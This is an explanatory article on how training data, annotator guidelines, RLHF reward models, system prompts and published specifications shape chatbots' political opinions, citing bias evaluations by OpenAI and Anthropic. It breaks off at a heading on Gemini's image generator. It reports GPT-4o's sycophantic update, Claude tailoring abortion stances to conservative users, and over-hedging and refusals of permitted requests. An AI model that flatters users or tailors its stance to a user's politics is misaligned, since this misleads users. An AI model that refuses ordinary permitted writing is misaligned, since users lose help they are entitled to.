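# Developer guidelines and system prompts as sources of chatbot opinions

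## How a chatbot comes to express an opinion

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok answer questions in ordinary language, and hundreds of millions of people ask them about politics. Their answers often lean toward one side. When asked about taxation, immigration or abortion, a chatbot may take a side, stress one set of facts, or decline to discuss the matter. This lean comes partly from the text on which the developer trained the underlying language model, and partly from annotators, whom developers pay to write, rate or rank answers during training. It also comes partly from what the developer writes: guidelines that tell annotators how to judge answers, published specifications of how a model should behave, and system prompts, which are instructions that the developer places before the user's message each time the model runs, usually out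 of the user's sight.

A chatbot may refuse to discuss abortion because annotators disliked opinionated answers, because their guidelines told them to mark such answers down, or because the system prompt forbids the topic. Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that developers disclose only part of the process. An outside observer therefore usually cannot tell which step produced the behaviour.

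### What counts as an expressed opinion

An opinion here is something a reader can find in a chatbot's answer, whether or not the chatbot has beliefs. Asked "Should abortion be legal?", a chatbot can take an explicit stance by answering yes, no, or up to some week of pregnancy. It can also convey an opinion less openly through its choice of facts and framing. An answer that takes no side can still open with deaths from unsafe abortions or with the development of the fetal heart, and can use "fetus" or "unborn child" throughout. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test for this kind of slant, in which testers send a model the same request from two opposing political sides and compare the replies. The replies score low if one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points.

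Refusals are more contentious. Anthropic trains Claude to withhold personal opinions on abortion, which it regards as a way of being fair to both sides. Timoneda replies that neutrality is itself a position on how to handle political speech, and counts an answer as a refusal if it surveys the arguments without taking a position. Refusals are worth counting because they can be selective. In Timoneda's experiment, scripted users with randomly assigned political identities talked to six chatbots. On abortion, Claude took a position for strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and for almost nobody else. Averaging the stances would have hidden this, because on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), a chatbot that always refuses and one that tells each side what it wants to hear can both average 5.

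Images can also express opinions. An image generator asked for a crowd outside an abortion clinic has to supply ages, sexes, clothes and placards that the request didn't specify.

A drawback of such a broad definition is that almost any answer to a political question counts as expressing an opinion. Saying that a chatbot "is biased" therefore means little until someone specifies whether the bias is in its stances, framing, refusals or depictions.

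### Training: the stages that change the weights

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which stay fixed while people use the model. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. That text contains the views of millions of authors, and the developer decides whose writing to include by choosing sources and filters. Filters can have unintended effects. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) cites C4, a large web collection whose filter against harmful content also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text.

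The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "Should abortion be legal?", it might well produce another survey question. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic public account of this step, covering OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those answers, using some 13,000 prompts. An annotator who writes "that is for the woman and her doctor to decide" as the ideal reply puts a stance directly into the training data. Existing models now write some of these examples too, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), so a new model can pick up an older model's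 leanings without an annotator's involvement.

Next come the rankings, the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For each prompt, Ouyang and colleagues showed an annotator between four and nine answers to put in order, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs with a preferred member. On these pairs they trained a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). The training fits the numbers so that

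P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)].

Suppose annotators prefer a hedged answer on abortion to a pro-choice one three times in four. The reward model then learns to score the hedged answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. In the last step, the chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights towards higher scores. A penalty of strength β discourages the chatbot from moving too far from the model that learned from the examples.

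Training can greatly amplify a modest preference. At the mathematical optimum of reward minus penalty, the odds of the hedged answer over the pro-choice one would rise by a factor of exp(1.1/β), or about 59,000 for β = 0.1. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but the calculation shows how a three-to-one preference among annotators could lead a chatbot to give every user nearly the same answer.

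The reward model thus combines many separate judgements into one standard, and it can have a lean of its own. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) tested seven openly available reward models by having them score answers to opinion-survey questions. The models favoured the same groups fairly consistently, and their scores came closest to the views of people from the American South with less formal education. This seems inconsistent with the left-of-centre lean that many studies find in finished chatbots. Open reward models may differ from commercial ones, or scores on survey items may be a poor guide to the long answers a chatbot learns to write.

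Ouyang and colleagues say they trained InstructGPT towards the annotators' preferences and their own, since they wrote the annotators' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. The model hedged too much, even when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. They suspected that this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows, but they did not test that explanation by retraining the model under different instructions. Such a guideline could easily push an answer on abortion towards "there are many views", even though it does not mention abortion.

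Guidelines also differ in how much they leave to the annotator. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as an example of its guidance. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instead asked 3,603 annotators in five countries to follow their own opinions rather than an external rubric.

Developers can also use AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human annotator and judges answers, often against principles the developer has written. Anthropic rewards Claude for answers close to a list of written character traits. One trait covers subjects, including abortion rights, on which Claude should discuss different perspectives without taking sides. It reads in part, "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". Whoever writes the trait decides the policy, though the judging model still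 has to interpret it. As with examples and rankings, the training changes the chatbot's weights.

Two recent studies point to different answers about how much of a model's political lean predates post-training, the later work described above. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training data of three open model families. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the pre-training text, and by more than six to one in the example answers used for one of the models. Across eight policy issues, the stance of the data correlated strongly with the stance of the model (0.88 on average), and most base models already leaned in the same direction. Each model's correlation is based on only eight points, and the researchers do not present it as proof of cause.

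Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked base and chat versions of seven models which side had acted more justifiably in disputes between countries. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from no significant preference to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour, and six of the seven models shifted in the direction one would expect from the maker's home country. Bladon and Bent concede that their forced-choice test might miss a preference that a base model has.

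The two results are compatible if pre-training sets a broad left–right direction and post-training adds or sharpens particular loyalties, which seems the most likely reading. But "the humans" in the second title covers many people. Turning a base model into a chat model introduces example answers, guidelines, annotators and sometimes AI feedback all at once, so comparing the two models cannot show whether the annotators or their employer caused the shift.

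### Deployment: what the developer adds around the model

Influences added after training do not change the model's weights. The best known is the system prompt, which often has several authors. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model's developer writes the first layer and a company building an app on the model adds another. The two companies usually cannot see each other's text, and the user sees neither layer. Both layers take precedence over what the user types. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models the same demographic information, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. All six wrote more biased descriptions of social groups when the information was in the system prompt. One sentence in the system prompt, such as "present both sides and do not give a view", might be enough to make a chatbot summarize the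 arguments about abortion instead of taking a stance.

A developer can also have software rewrite a request before it reaches the model that answers it. For example, if a user types "draw people outside an abortion clinic", the software might add a phrase about who the people should be, and the model then generates the picture from the longer text. The developer writes the rule for the rewriting, even when another model applies it.

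When a chatbot searches the web before it answers, the material it works from depends partly on who published the pages and how the search engine ranked them. The developer decides when the chatbot searches and which sources it may use. Chatbots search often on some subjects. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that, in tests, two Claude models searched the web for 92 and 95 percent of questions about the American midterm elections. A chatbot that answers a question about abortion using a newspaper's account of a court ruling may also adopt the newspaper's framing.

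The last influence on a chatbot's answers is filtering. Timoneda mentions classifiers that block a request before it reaches the model and filters that alter an answer before it reaches the user. To the user, a blocked question about abortion can look the same as a refusal the model learned in training.

### Three effects, defined

A chatbot's answer to a question q depends on its weights W, the system-level instructions S (system prompts, rewritten requests and other hidden additions) and the retrieved pages R. The same question can get different answers on different runs, so O(W, S, R, q) denotes a probability distribution over answers. The weights depend on the training data D, the guidelines G (including any written principles the developer uses in training) and the annotators A, so W = W(D, G, A). Output filters are assumed to stay the same throughout.

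Comparing two distributions requires an average score, M, such as the share of answers that are refusals or the mean position on the 0–10 abortion scale. Three differences matter, and a prime marks whatever has changed.

- Instruction effect: M(W, S′, R, q) − M(W, S, R, q)
- Guideline effect: M(W(D, G′, A), S, R, q) − M(W(D, G, A), S, R, q)
- Annotator effect: M(W(D, G, A′), S, R, q) − M(W(D, G, A), S, R, q)

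In the abortion example, the instruction effect is the change in the chatbot's answers when the developer adds "do not take sides" to the system prompt of a finished model. For the guideline effect, the developer keeps the same annotators but tells them to prefer answers that only state the current law, then trains again. For the annotator effect, the developer keeps the original guideline, such as "prefer the more balanced answer", but replaces a mostly secular group of annotators with regular churchgoers, then trains again. The two groups may well disagree about which answers are balanced. The first two effects result from developer interventions, which are choices in the developer's written instructions that change the views a chatbot expresses.

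The guideline and annotator effects are harder to separate in practice than by definition, because they depend on each other. Annotators have no room to disagree about abortion if the guideline dictates the answer, but they do if it asks for their own opinion, so an annotator effect can only be measured relative to a particular G. Developers also choose their annotators. Ouyang and colleagues selected contractors partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task, so the developer's preferences enter through A as well as through G. When a model does the judging, A is absent from that step, although earlier annotators may have shaped the judge.

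Changing the system prompt (S) can also change R, because it can affect how often the chatbot searches. To measure the instruction effect as defined, an experimenter has to supply the same pages with both prompts. Otherwise the measurement includes the effect of whatever the new searches turned up.

A developer may have shaped a chatbot's opinions even if removing the system prompt barely changes them, because the same policy may also have been trained into the model. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to be politically neutral and repeats that policy in the system prompt on Claude.ai. Someone who removed the prompt and saw little change might wrongly conclude that the company's instructions hardly matter.

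### Why the source matters

A company can change a system prompt faster than it can change the model, and fewer people need to agree to it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours even though the old weights were ready to use. If there had been no acceptable older version, OpenAI would have had to train the model again.

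A single person may be able to edit a chatbot's prompt. According to xAI's account in Newsday (2025), one employee made the change, at 3:15 in the morning, that led Grok to talk about "white genocide" in South Africa in May 2025. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours of spreading.

A leaning trained into a model's weights takes longer to add or remove than one written into a prompt. Timoneda notes that developers can repeat the later training stages with new rules and new preference data at much less cost than a full retraining. In the meantime, they can use a prompt to mask the leaning. But this works only where the prompt is present, and programmers who reach a model through its API, the interface for other software, often do so without the consumer app's prompt.

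A prompt's influence is also easier to detect than that of training. Within days of the GPT-4o episode, Willison (2025) had compared leaked copies of the old and new system prompts and found a line in the old one telling the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. An OpenAI employee had also blamed the system message. The company's fuller account, published that same week, mainly blamed training, particularly a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Outsiders could read the prompt line themselves, but they had to rely on OpenAI's account of the reward signal.

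## What developers have told annotators and models to say about politics

Developers rarely publish their annotator guidelines, but on 16 February 2023, when conservative outlets were accusing ChatGPT of liberal bias, OpenAI released the portion of its own that covers political and controversial topics. Kopytoff (2023) reports in *‘I can’t answer that’* that the document was dated July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's launch, and that OpenAI updated it that December.

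### OpenAI's guidelines for annotators

Under the heading "What if the User writes something about a 'culture war' topic?", OpenAI listed abortion, homosexuality, transgender rights, and cultural conflicts over values, morality and lifestyle. According to The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules*, OpenAI wanted the chatbot to respond to such topics by offering to describe the viewpoints of people and movements, and by breaking loaded questions into simpler factual ones. If a user asked for an argument for a position, the chatbot should generally write it. OpenAI's example was an argument for using more fossil fuels, which the chatbot should provide "without qualifiers".

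OpenAI told annotators that the chatbot should not argue in its own voice for ideas and crimes that had led to massive loss of life, such as genocide, slavery and terrorist attacks, though it could describe what historical people and movements had argued. It should also never affiliate with one side, such as a political party, or judge a group as good or bad.

Under OpenAI's rules, an annotator comparing two replies to "Should abortion be legal?" should prefer one that offers to set out what each movement believes over one that answers yes. But if the user types "write an argument for banning abortion", the annotator should prefer a reply that makes the case over one that adds the pro-choice response. OpenAI was restricting the opinions that ChatGPT presents as its own, so a chatbot trained this way can write opposite, one-sided essays for two users without breaking a rule.

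Annotators still had to decide much themselves, such as which viewpoints deserved a mention and in what order. OpenAI held weekly meetings with them to answer questions and clarify the guidance, so their instructions went beyond the written document. The company called the annotators' demographics "an additional source of potential bias" and said it was working on a way to share aggregated figures.

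One complaint in the conservative press was that ChatGPT had refused to write the very argument in the fossil-fuel example. The dates fit two explanations. Annotators may have had the instruction before the launch, in which case the refusal is an early example of a model failing to learn a guideline. Or OpenAI may have added the example in December, after people had complained, in which case critics influenced the guidelines.

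OpenAI denied that it had intended a political lean when it wrote G. It said it had explicitly told annotators not to favour any political group, and that biases which emerged anyway were "bugs, not features". Some evidence supports this. Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump* reported that the company could not explain some of the chatbot's refusals, and argued that the evidence pointed to unintentional bias, including in the internet text used for training. Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes asking ChatGPT in separate queries whether Joe Biden and Donald Trump were good presidents. Both answers began with a statement of neutrality, but only the one on Biden went on to list "notable accomplishments", which an annotator following the guidelines should have marked down.

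But the defence concerns only what OpenAI intended, and a developer can cause a lean it did not want. For example, annotators might well apply the rule against judging a group as good or bad more readily to a harsh answer about immigrants than to one about billionaires, because they think of immigrants as a group and of billionaires as rich individuals. The resulting lean would be a bug by OpenAI's definition, but it would still depend on a sentence that OpenAI wrote. Nobody outside the company could have checked for this effect, because that would have required retraining the model without the sentence.

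### Deciding what is controversial

The instruction "Avoid taking a position on controversial topics" depends on a political decision, even though it sounds apolitical, because someone must decide which topics are controversial before an annotator can apply it.

OpenAI's 2022 list classifies homosexuality as controversial and slavery as settled. Someone who thinks the equal worth of gay people is as settled as the wrongness of slavery will read a balanced survey of views on homosexuality as a concession to the other side. Abortion is a harder case because OpenAI drew its line at ideas that had led to massive loss of life, and many opponents of abortion believe it fits this description. To them, a chatbot that writes the case for legal abortion on request is doing what OpenAI forbade for genocide. OpenAI must have taken a position, either by rejecting that view or by deciding that a view so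 widely disputed could not trigger the exception.

Factual disputes raise the same problem. The Verge asked whether ChatGPT should argue that climate change is part of a natural cycle because a vocal group believes it, and whether OpenAI should be the one to separate "misinformation" from "controversial statements". OpenAI's 2024 rules gave the example of a user who insists that the Earth is flat. In the approved reply, ChatGPT would state the scientific consensus once, say that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs, and stop trying to persuade the user.

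In 2025 OpenAI was more explicit about moral questions. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* reports that ChatGPT should still call "fundamental human rights violations" such as genocide and slavery wrong. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* discusses another worked example, the question "Do Black lives matter?" OpenAI wanted the chatbot to affirm that they do and that all lives matter, then give some context. OpenAI had to pick some wording, and none was neutral between the movement's supporters and opponents. A supporter could object to this one because "all lives matter" is the opponents' slogan, and an opponent could object because the reply starts by agreeing with the movement.

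There is still a good argument for reticence. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could shift opinion on abortion more than any newspaper if it took sides, while a survey of the arguments at least leaves the decision to the reader. OpenAI says it wants an assistant "to assist humanity, not to shape it". This argument supports reticence on questions where reasonable people disagree, but developers still need another way to decide which questions those are.

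### From guidelines to a model specification

OpenAI published its first *Model Spec*, a public statement of how its models should behave, in May 2024. Its stated purpose was to guide the researchers and annotators who create data for RLHF. OpenAI had not yet used it in that form, though parts of it came from the company's existing RLHF instructions. The defaults relevant to politics were "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

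OpenAI's February 2025 rewrite of its Model Spec expanded the document from about 10 pages to 63, by The Verge's count, and made "intellectual freedom" central. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the new version kept the objective point of view and added a requirement that the model present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. No topic was off limits unless it conflicted with a safety rule. OpenAI also barred the model from helping with the targeted manipulation of political views.

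The rewrite came out a few weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and the press noted the timing. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company was responding to the new administration and cited a "long-held belief in giving users more control". The older documents give some support to that denial. By February 2023 at the latest, OpenAI had told annotators to reward one-sided arguments when users asked for them, and that same month it promised to let users customize ChatGPT's behaviour. The documents don't show why OpenAI made the theme so prominent when it did.

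#### Who may change the default

The February rewrite already ranked instructions by authority. In September 2025 OpenAI revised the ranking to root, system, developer, user and guideline, from strongest to weakest (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can set system rules. "Developer" here means a company that builds an app on OpenAI's API, and "user" means the person typing. A hint from the context is enough to override a guideline. In its October edition, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who lifts the guideline against swearing by asking for a realistic pirate.

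Objectivity is a user-level default, one step above guidelines. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override a default at this level, because such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A conservative magazine could therefore build a chatbot on the API and instruct it to argue against abortion, and the model should comply. A ChatGPT user could ask for the pro-choice case and get it. A user who only sounds conservative should get the same balanced answer as everyone else. If an OpenAI model tailored its answers on abortion as Timoneda saw Claude do, it would break this rule.

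OpenAI also pledges never to use system messages in ChatGPT and its other consumer products to "intentionally compromise objectivity". It encourages API customers to follow the same principle but doesn't require it. An outsider would find it hard to detect a breach because the pledge concerns system prompts. The pledge covers only intentional compromises, so it doesn't rule out the unintended effects that OpenAI called bugs in 2023.

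OpenAI argues that even capable models need written guidelines, because intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success has an objective test, but does not determine which trade-offs to make between values. It also wants models to behave predictably. If a model worked out afresh in every conversation how to weigh neutrality against a free exchange of ideas, it would treat similar users differently.

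#### The version now in force

OpenAI issued the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* groups the rules under five values: the model should stay faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people decide things for themselves, and act with care. The rules on politics have changed little, and objectivity remains a strong default. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, reports that users and developers may explicitly request a viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what the user would like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the text with the previous edition and found that the red lines had not changed and the chain of command had not fundamentally changed. His main complaint is that many of the new examples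 have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what OpenAI wants in hard cases.

Politics may be one of those hard cases. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how the model should use past conversations and stored memories to understand what a person wants. Months of stored conversations will often reveal how a user votes. The model is supposed to use such context to be more helpful, but ignore it when choosing how to present abortion. That distinction seems difficult to train, because the choice of which facts to mention affects both helpfulness and framing.

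OpenAI's election rules limit what people may do with the model. In 2022 the company listed "content attempting to influence the political process" among the things ChatGPT should not produce. Read literally, this would cover a single persuasive essay. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) sets the limit by scale, barring anyone from using OpenAI's products to create or distribute mass campaign messages, including images and video, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use the products for internal briefings, planning, translation and everyday writing. OpenAI also refuses political advertisements and says it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT's answers politically neutral.

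### Anthropic's constitution and system prompt

In the January 2026 version of its specification, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side of a political divide. It says Claude should by default give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms in place of loaded ones, and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Anthropic adds that Claude should avoid false balance and, where the evidence is clear, say so plainly. Companies that build on Claude can change these political defaults within limits.

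Mowshowitz says OpenAI's document relies on rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue. Despite this difference, the two companies set almost the same default for contested political questions. Both want the model to describe the dispute without taking a side.

They differ more over requests for one-sided writing. In the published Claude.ai system prompts for its late-2025 models, Anthropic told Claude to treat a request for persuasive political writing as a request for the best case that the position's defenders would make, and to write it even if Claude strongly disagreed. The only exceptions were very extreme positions, such as advocating targeted political violence. This matches what OpenAI told annotators in 2022, except that Anthropic also told Claude to end such a piece with opposing perspectives or empirical disputes. OpenAI had wanted the fossil-fuel argument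 without qualifiers, and each company regards its own approach as the even-handed one.

The same prompt tells Claude that it need not deny having political opinions and may decline to share them, as a professional might at work. The developer's instruction thus covers how to refuse as well as whether to. A reader who saw only the refusal could easily attribute its politeness to annotators' preferences.

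### Training a model on the document itself

In 2022, OpenAI's guidelines influenced ChatGPT only through annotators' rankings and the reward model. Developers have since shortened this process. In its first Model Spec, OpenAI said it was already working on techniques to let models learn from the document directly.

One such technique is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI's Guan and colleagues described in 2024 and applied to safety rules. It works roughly as follows.

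1. The researchers place the relevant part of the specification in front of a model, together with a user's request, and have the model reason about the rules before it answers.
2. A judge model, which also has the text of the rules, scores the results, and the researchers keep the good ones.
3. They delete the specification from the prompts and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it. The model has to learn the rules, because it can no longer look them up.
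4. In a further round of reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers and the training pushes the model towards higher scores.

No annotator writes or ranks an answer in these steps. The reward model r(x, y) from the previous section reflected the guidelines only through the annotators' choices. The judge reads the guidelines G directly, so its score can be written r(x, y; G). If OpenAI replaced "describe several viewpoints" with "state only the current law", the score of every answer about abortion could change the same day. Annotators would first have to learn the new rule and rank answers again. The guideline effect should therefore be larger and quicker under this method, and the annotator effect smaller. Experiments with altered principles can test this prediction.

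A judge model still has to interpret the rules and decide what counts as a viewpoint worth describing, and judge models disagree. In *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), three judge models graded the same answers against the same rules. Google's gemini-2.0-flash was relatively lenient, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was relatively harsh, and Anthropic's claude-3-7-sonnet was harsher on Anthropic's own models than on most others. A developer who swaps one judge for another changes something more like A than G, even though no person is involved.

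It is also unclear how much of any published specification is used word for word in training. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people, and does not explain how it trains each behaviour. The October 2026 announcement suggests that the company wants a closer link. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models internalize the principles and concedes that current models do not yet fully reflect them.

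### Leaked guidelines at xAI and an Apple contractor

OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to publish. Two press reports from 2025 concern annotator guidelines that the companies had kept to themselves.

Business Insider published a report in February 2025 based on internal training documents from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and interviews with people who worked on its chatbot, Grok. In the documents, xAI told annotators, whom it calls tutors, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers. It also listed subjects such as racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism as "social phobias" that Grok should avoid unless a user raised them. One worker thought the aim was to train "the MAGA version of ChatGPT".

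That remark is an impression, and the report had no before-and-after test of Grok. OpenAI had told annotators to avoid both sides, while xAI's documents told them which side's errors to look for. Even a politically balanced group of annotators would then introduce a slant. Suppose a batch holds 100 answers that slant left and 100 that slant right, and annotators told to look for left slant catch 80 percent of the left-slanting answers and 40 percent of the right-slanting ones. Then 20 left-slanting answers and 60 right-slanting ones remain.

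xAI could reply that the batch was never balanced. If it began with 150 left-slanting answers and 50 right-slanting ones, the same annotators would leave 30 of each. Ceron and colleagues did find more left-leaning than right-leaning text in the training data they sampled, so this reply isn't silly. Whether a one-directional guideline adds a bias or cancels one depends on where the model started and how hard the annotators look, and xAI has published neither. Grok's system prompts, which xAI changed several times in 2025, act on top of whatever the annotators taught it.

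In September 2025, Politico reported on guidelines for evaluating answers from an Apple chatbot, used by annotators in Barcelona working for the contractor TransPerfect. Politico compared versions from before and after Trump's return to office. In the March 2025 version, a reference to systemic racism had been removed from the passage on intolerance, and diversity policies had been added to the controversial topics. Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach or policy "completely false".

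Apple's denial and Politico's report can both be accurate. A company can edit its guidelines without considering the edit a new policy, and such guidelines change often. But adding a subject to the list of controversial topics changes what "balanced" means to an annotator. If diversity policies are controversial, annotators should rate an answer that simply praises them lower. Apple's general statement does not address the edited passages, and Politico's comparison cannot show whether the edits changed any answers on users' phones.

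### Whether models follow the rules

A written rule matters only if the model follows it. OpenAI has said since 2024 that its models don't yet fully follow its rules, and in 2026 it explained why. Training lags behind new rules, can accidentally teach behavior that contradicts the rules, and can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then go wrong on new kinds of questions.

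Ahmed and colleagues measured how closely models' answers follow developers' written rules. They took 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot that Google's DeepMind described in 2022. They used gpt-4.1 to generate scenarios and test prompts for each statement, and to score how challenging the prompts were. They kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all, and gave them to 16 models from six developers. Judge models then assessed whether each answer followed the statement.

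When each model was tested against its own developer's rules, claude-3-7-sonnet followed them 84 percent of the time, gpt-4.1 74 percent and gemini-2.0-flash 64 percent. (The paper's introduction gives 79 percent for gpt-4.1 and does not explain the difference.) The older gpt-4o followed OpenAI's rules more closely than gpt-4.1 did, and claude-3-5-sonnet followed Anthropic's more closely than its successor did. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but gpt-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation.

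The researchers chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers, so these percentages don't estimate how often a model breaks its rules in ordinary use. Google's score is the least informative, since nobody had promised that Gemini would follow rules written for Sparrow. The political results rest on very little data. With 20 prompts per statement and a score near 74 percent, sampling error alone is about 19 percentage points either way. Wording also matters a great deal. Claude models did well on OpenAI's rules overall but badly on the one requiring brief refusals without preaching, because they tend to explain themselves. The models are also old, and OpenAI retired gpt-4o and gpt-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026.

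In March 2026, OpenAI released its own test, Model Spec Evals, with a small number of scenarios for as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible. OpenAI reports that newer models did broadly better than older ones, but attributes a small part of the improvement to marking older models against rules that did not exist when it trained them.

#### OpenAI's test of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers only politics. OpenAI chose 100 topics from American party platforms and cultural disputes and wrote five questions on each: liberal charged, liberal neutral, neutral, conservative neutral and conservative charged. On immigration, the charged liberal question asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die. The charged conservative question describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't at the border.

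GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- declining to engage without a valid reason under the Model Spec

The worst-case bias scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal questions made them less objective than charged conservative ones did. Biased answers usually expressed a personal opinion, covered only one side or amplified the slant of the question.

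That asymmetry is the test's closest indication of which way ChatGPT leans. The five faults are scored without regard to political direction, so a model whose errors were split evenly between left and right would score the same as one whose errors all leaned left. The test covers only American English, although OpenAI says early results elsewhere are similar, and it excludes answers that use web search.

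OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. The rate is low partly because most questions aren't about politics. It allows for up to 100 biased answers in a million. If 1 percent of all answers concern politics, up to 1 in 100 political answers could be biased. If only 0.1 percent do, it could be up to 1 in 10. OpenAI acknowledges that the low rate reflects the rarity of slanted questions as well as the model's behaviour, but it doesn't give the share of political questions, so readers can't separate the two effects.

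#### Anthropic's paired prompts

In November 2025 Anthropic published the results of its test with paired requests from opposing political sides. The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, in nine kinds of task such as essays, analysis and humour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies in each pair were equally engaged and well made. It also recorded whether each reply acknowledged opposing views or was a refusal.

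Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95 percent of pairs and Sonnet 4.5 in 94 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. The models differed more in how often their replies mentioned the other side's case. Opus 4.1's did so 46 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.5's 28 percent.

Unlike OpenAI's design, pairing doesn't require a standard for a perfectly objective essay on gun control, because the grader only has to judge whether one side got a better essay than the other. But two equally evasive replies also look even-handed, so Anthropic counts refusals separately. Anthropic also ran the models with their public system prompts where these existed. The scores therefore measure a model together with its instructions, M(W, S, R, q) in the earlier notation, and don't show how much the weights contributed.

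### Companies that grade themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic write the rules, train the models, design the tests and supply the graders. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (2025) objects that OpenAI never defines "bias" and that the faults it measures mostly concern conduct (expressing opinions, echoing the user's emotion, covering one side). An answer can avoid all of these faults and still be false. The article also objects to OpenAI using its own model as the grader.

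Ahmed and colleagues have some evidence on the worry about graders. They found that gpt-4.1 and gemini-2.0-flash slightly preferred their own answers when they applied their own makers' rules, whereas claude-3-7-sonnet was harder on Anthropic's models. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade its pairs, and the two graders agreed on 92 percent of them, compared with 85 percent agreement between people in a similar exercise. Anthropic's test ranked two competitors slightly above Claude, a result the company would presumably have avoided if it had rigged the test.

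The companies can answer the complaint about definitions by saying that they have published them. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) presents the Model Spec as a way for the public to see whether a behaviour is intended. This is an improvement on February 2023, when readers had to take "bugs, not features" on trust. If ChatGPT now gives a personal opinion on abortion unprompted, anyone can look up the rule and call it a bug. But OpenAI published only a simplified version of its grader's instructions, without the detailed text for each of the five faults, and it says that the public Model Spec may not include every detail. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun the test or change the parts they dislike.

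Publishing a definition lets people dispute it but doesn't make it neutral. Joanne Jang, who worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, told The Verge in 2025 that no single standard would please everyone. The tests support her point because they count one-sided coverage as a fault only where several "legitimate" viewpoints exist. A grader must therefore first decide whether a question is still open, as OpenAI's annotators had to in 2022.

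## Google Gemini's image generator in 2024

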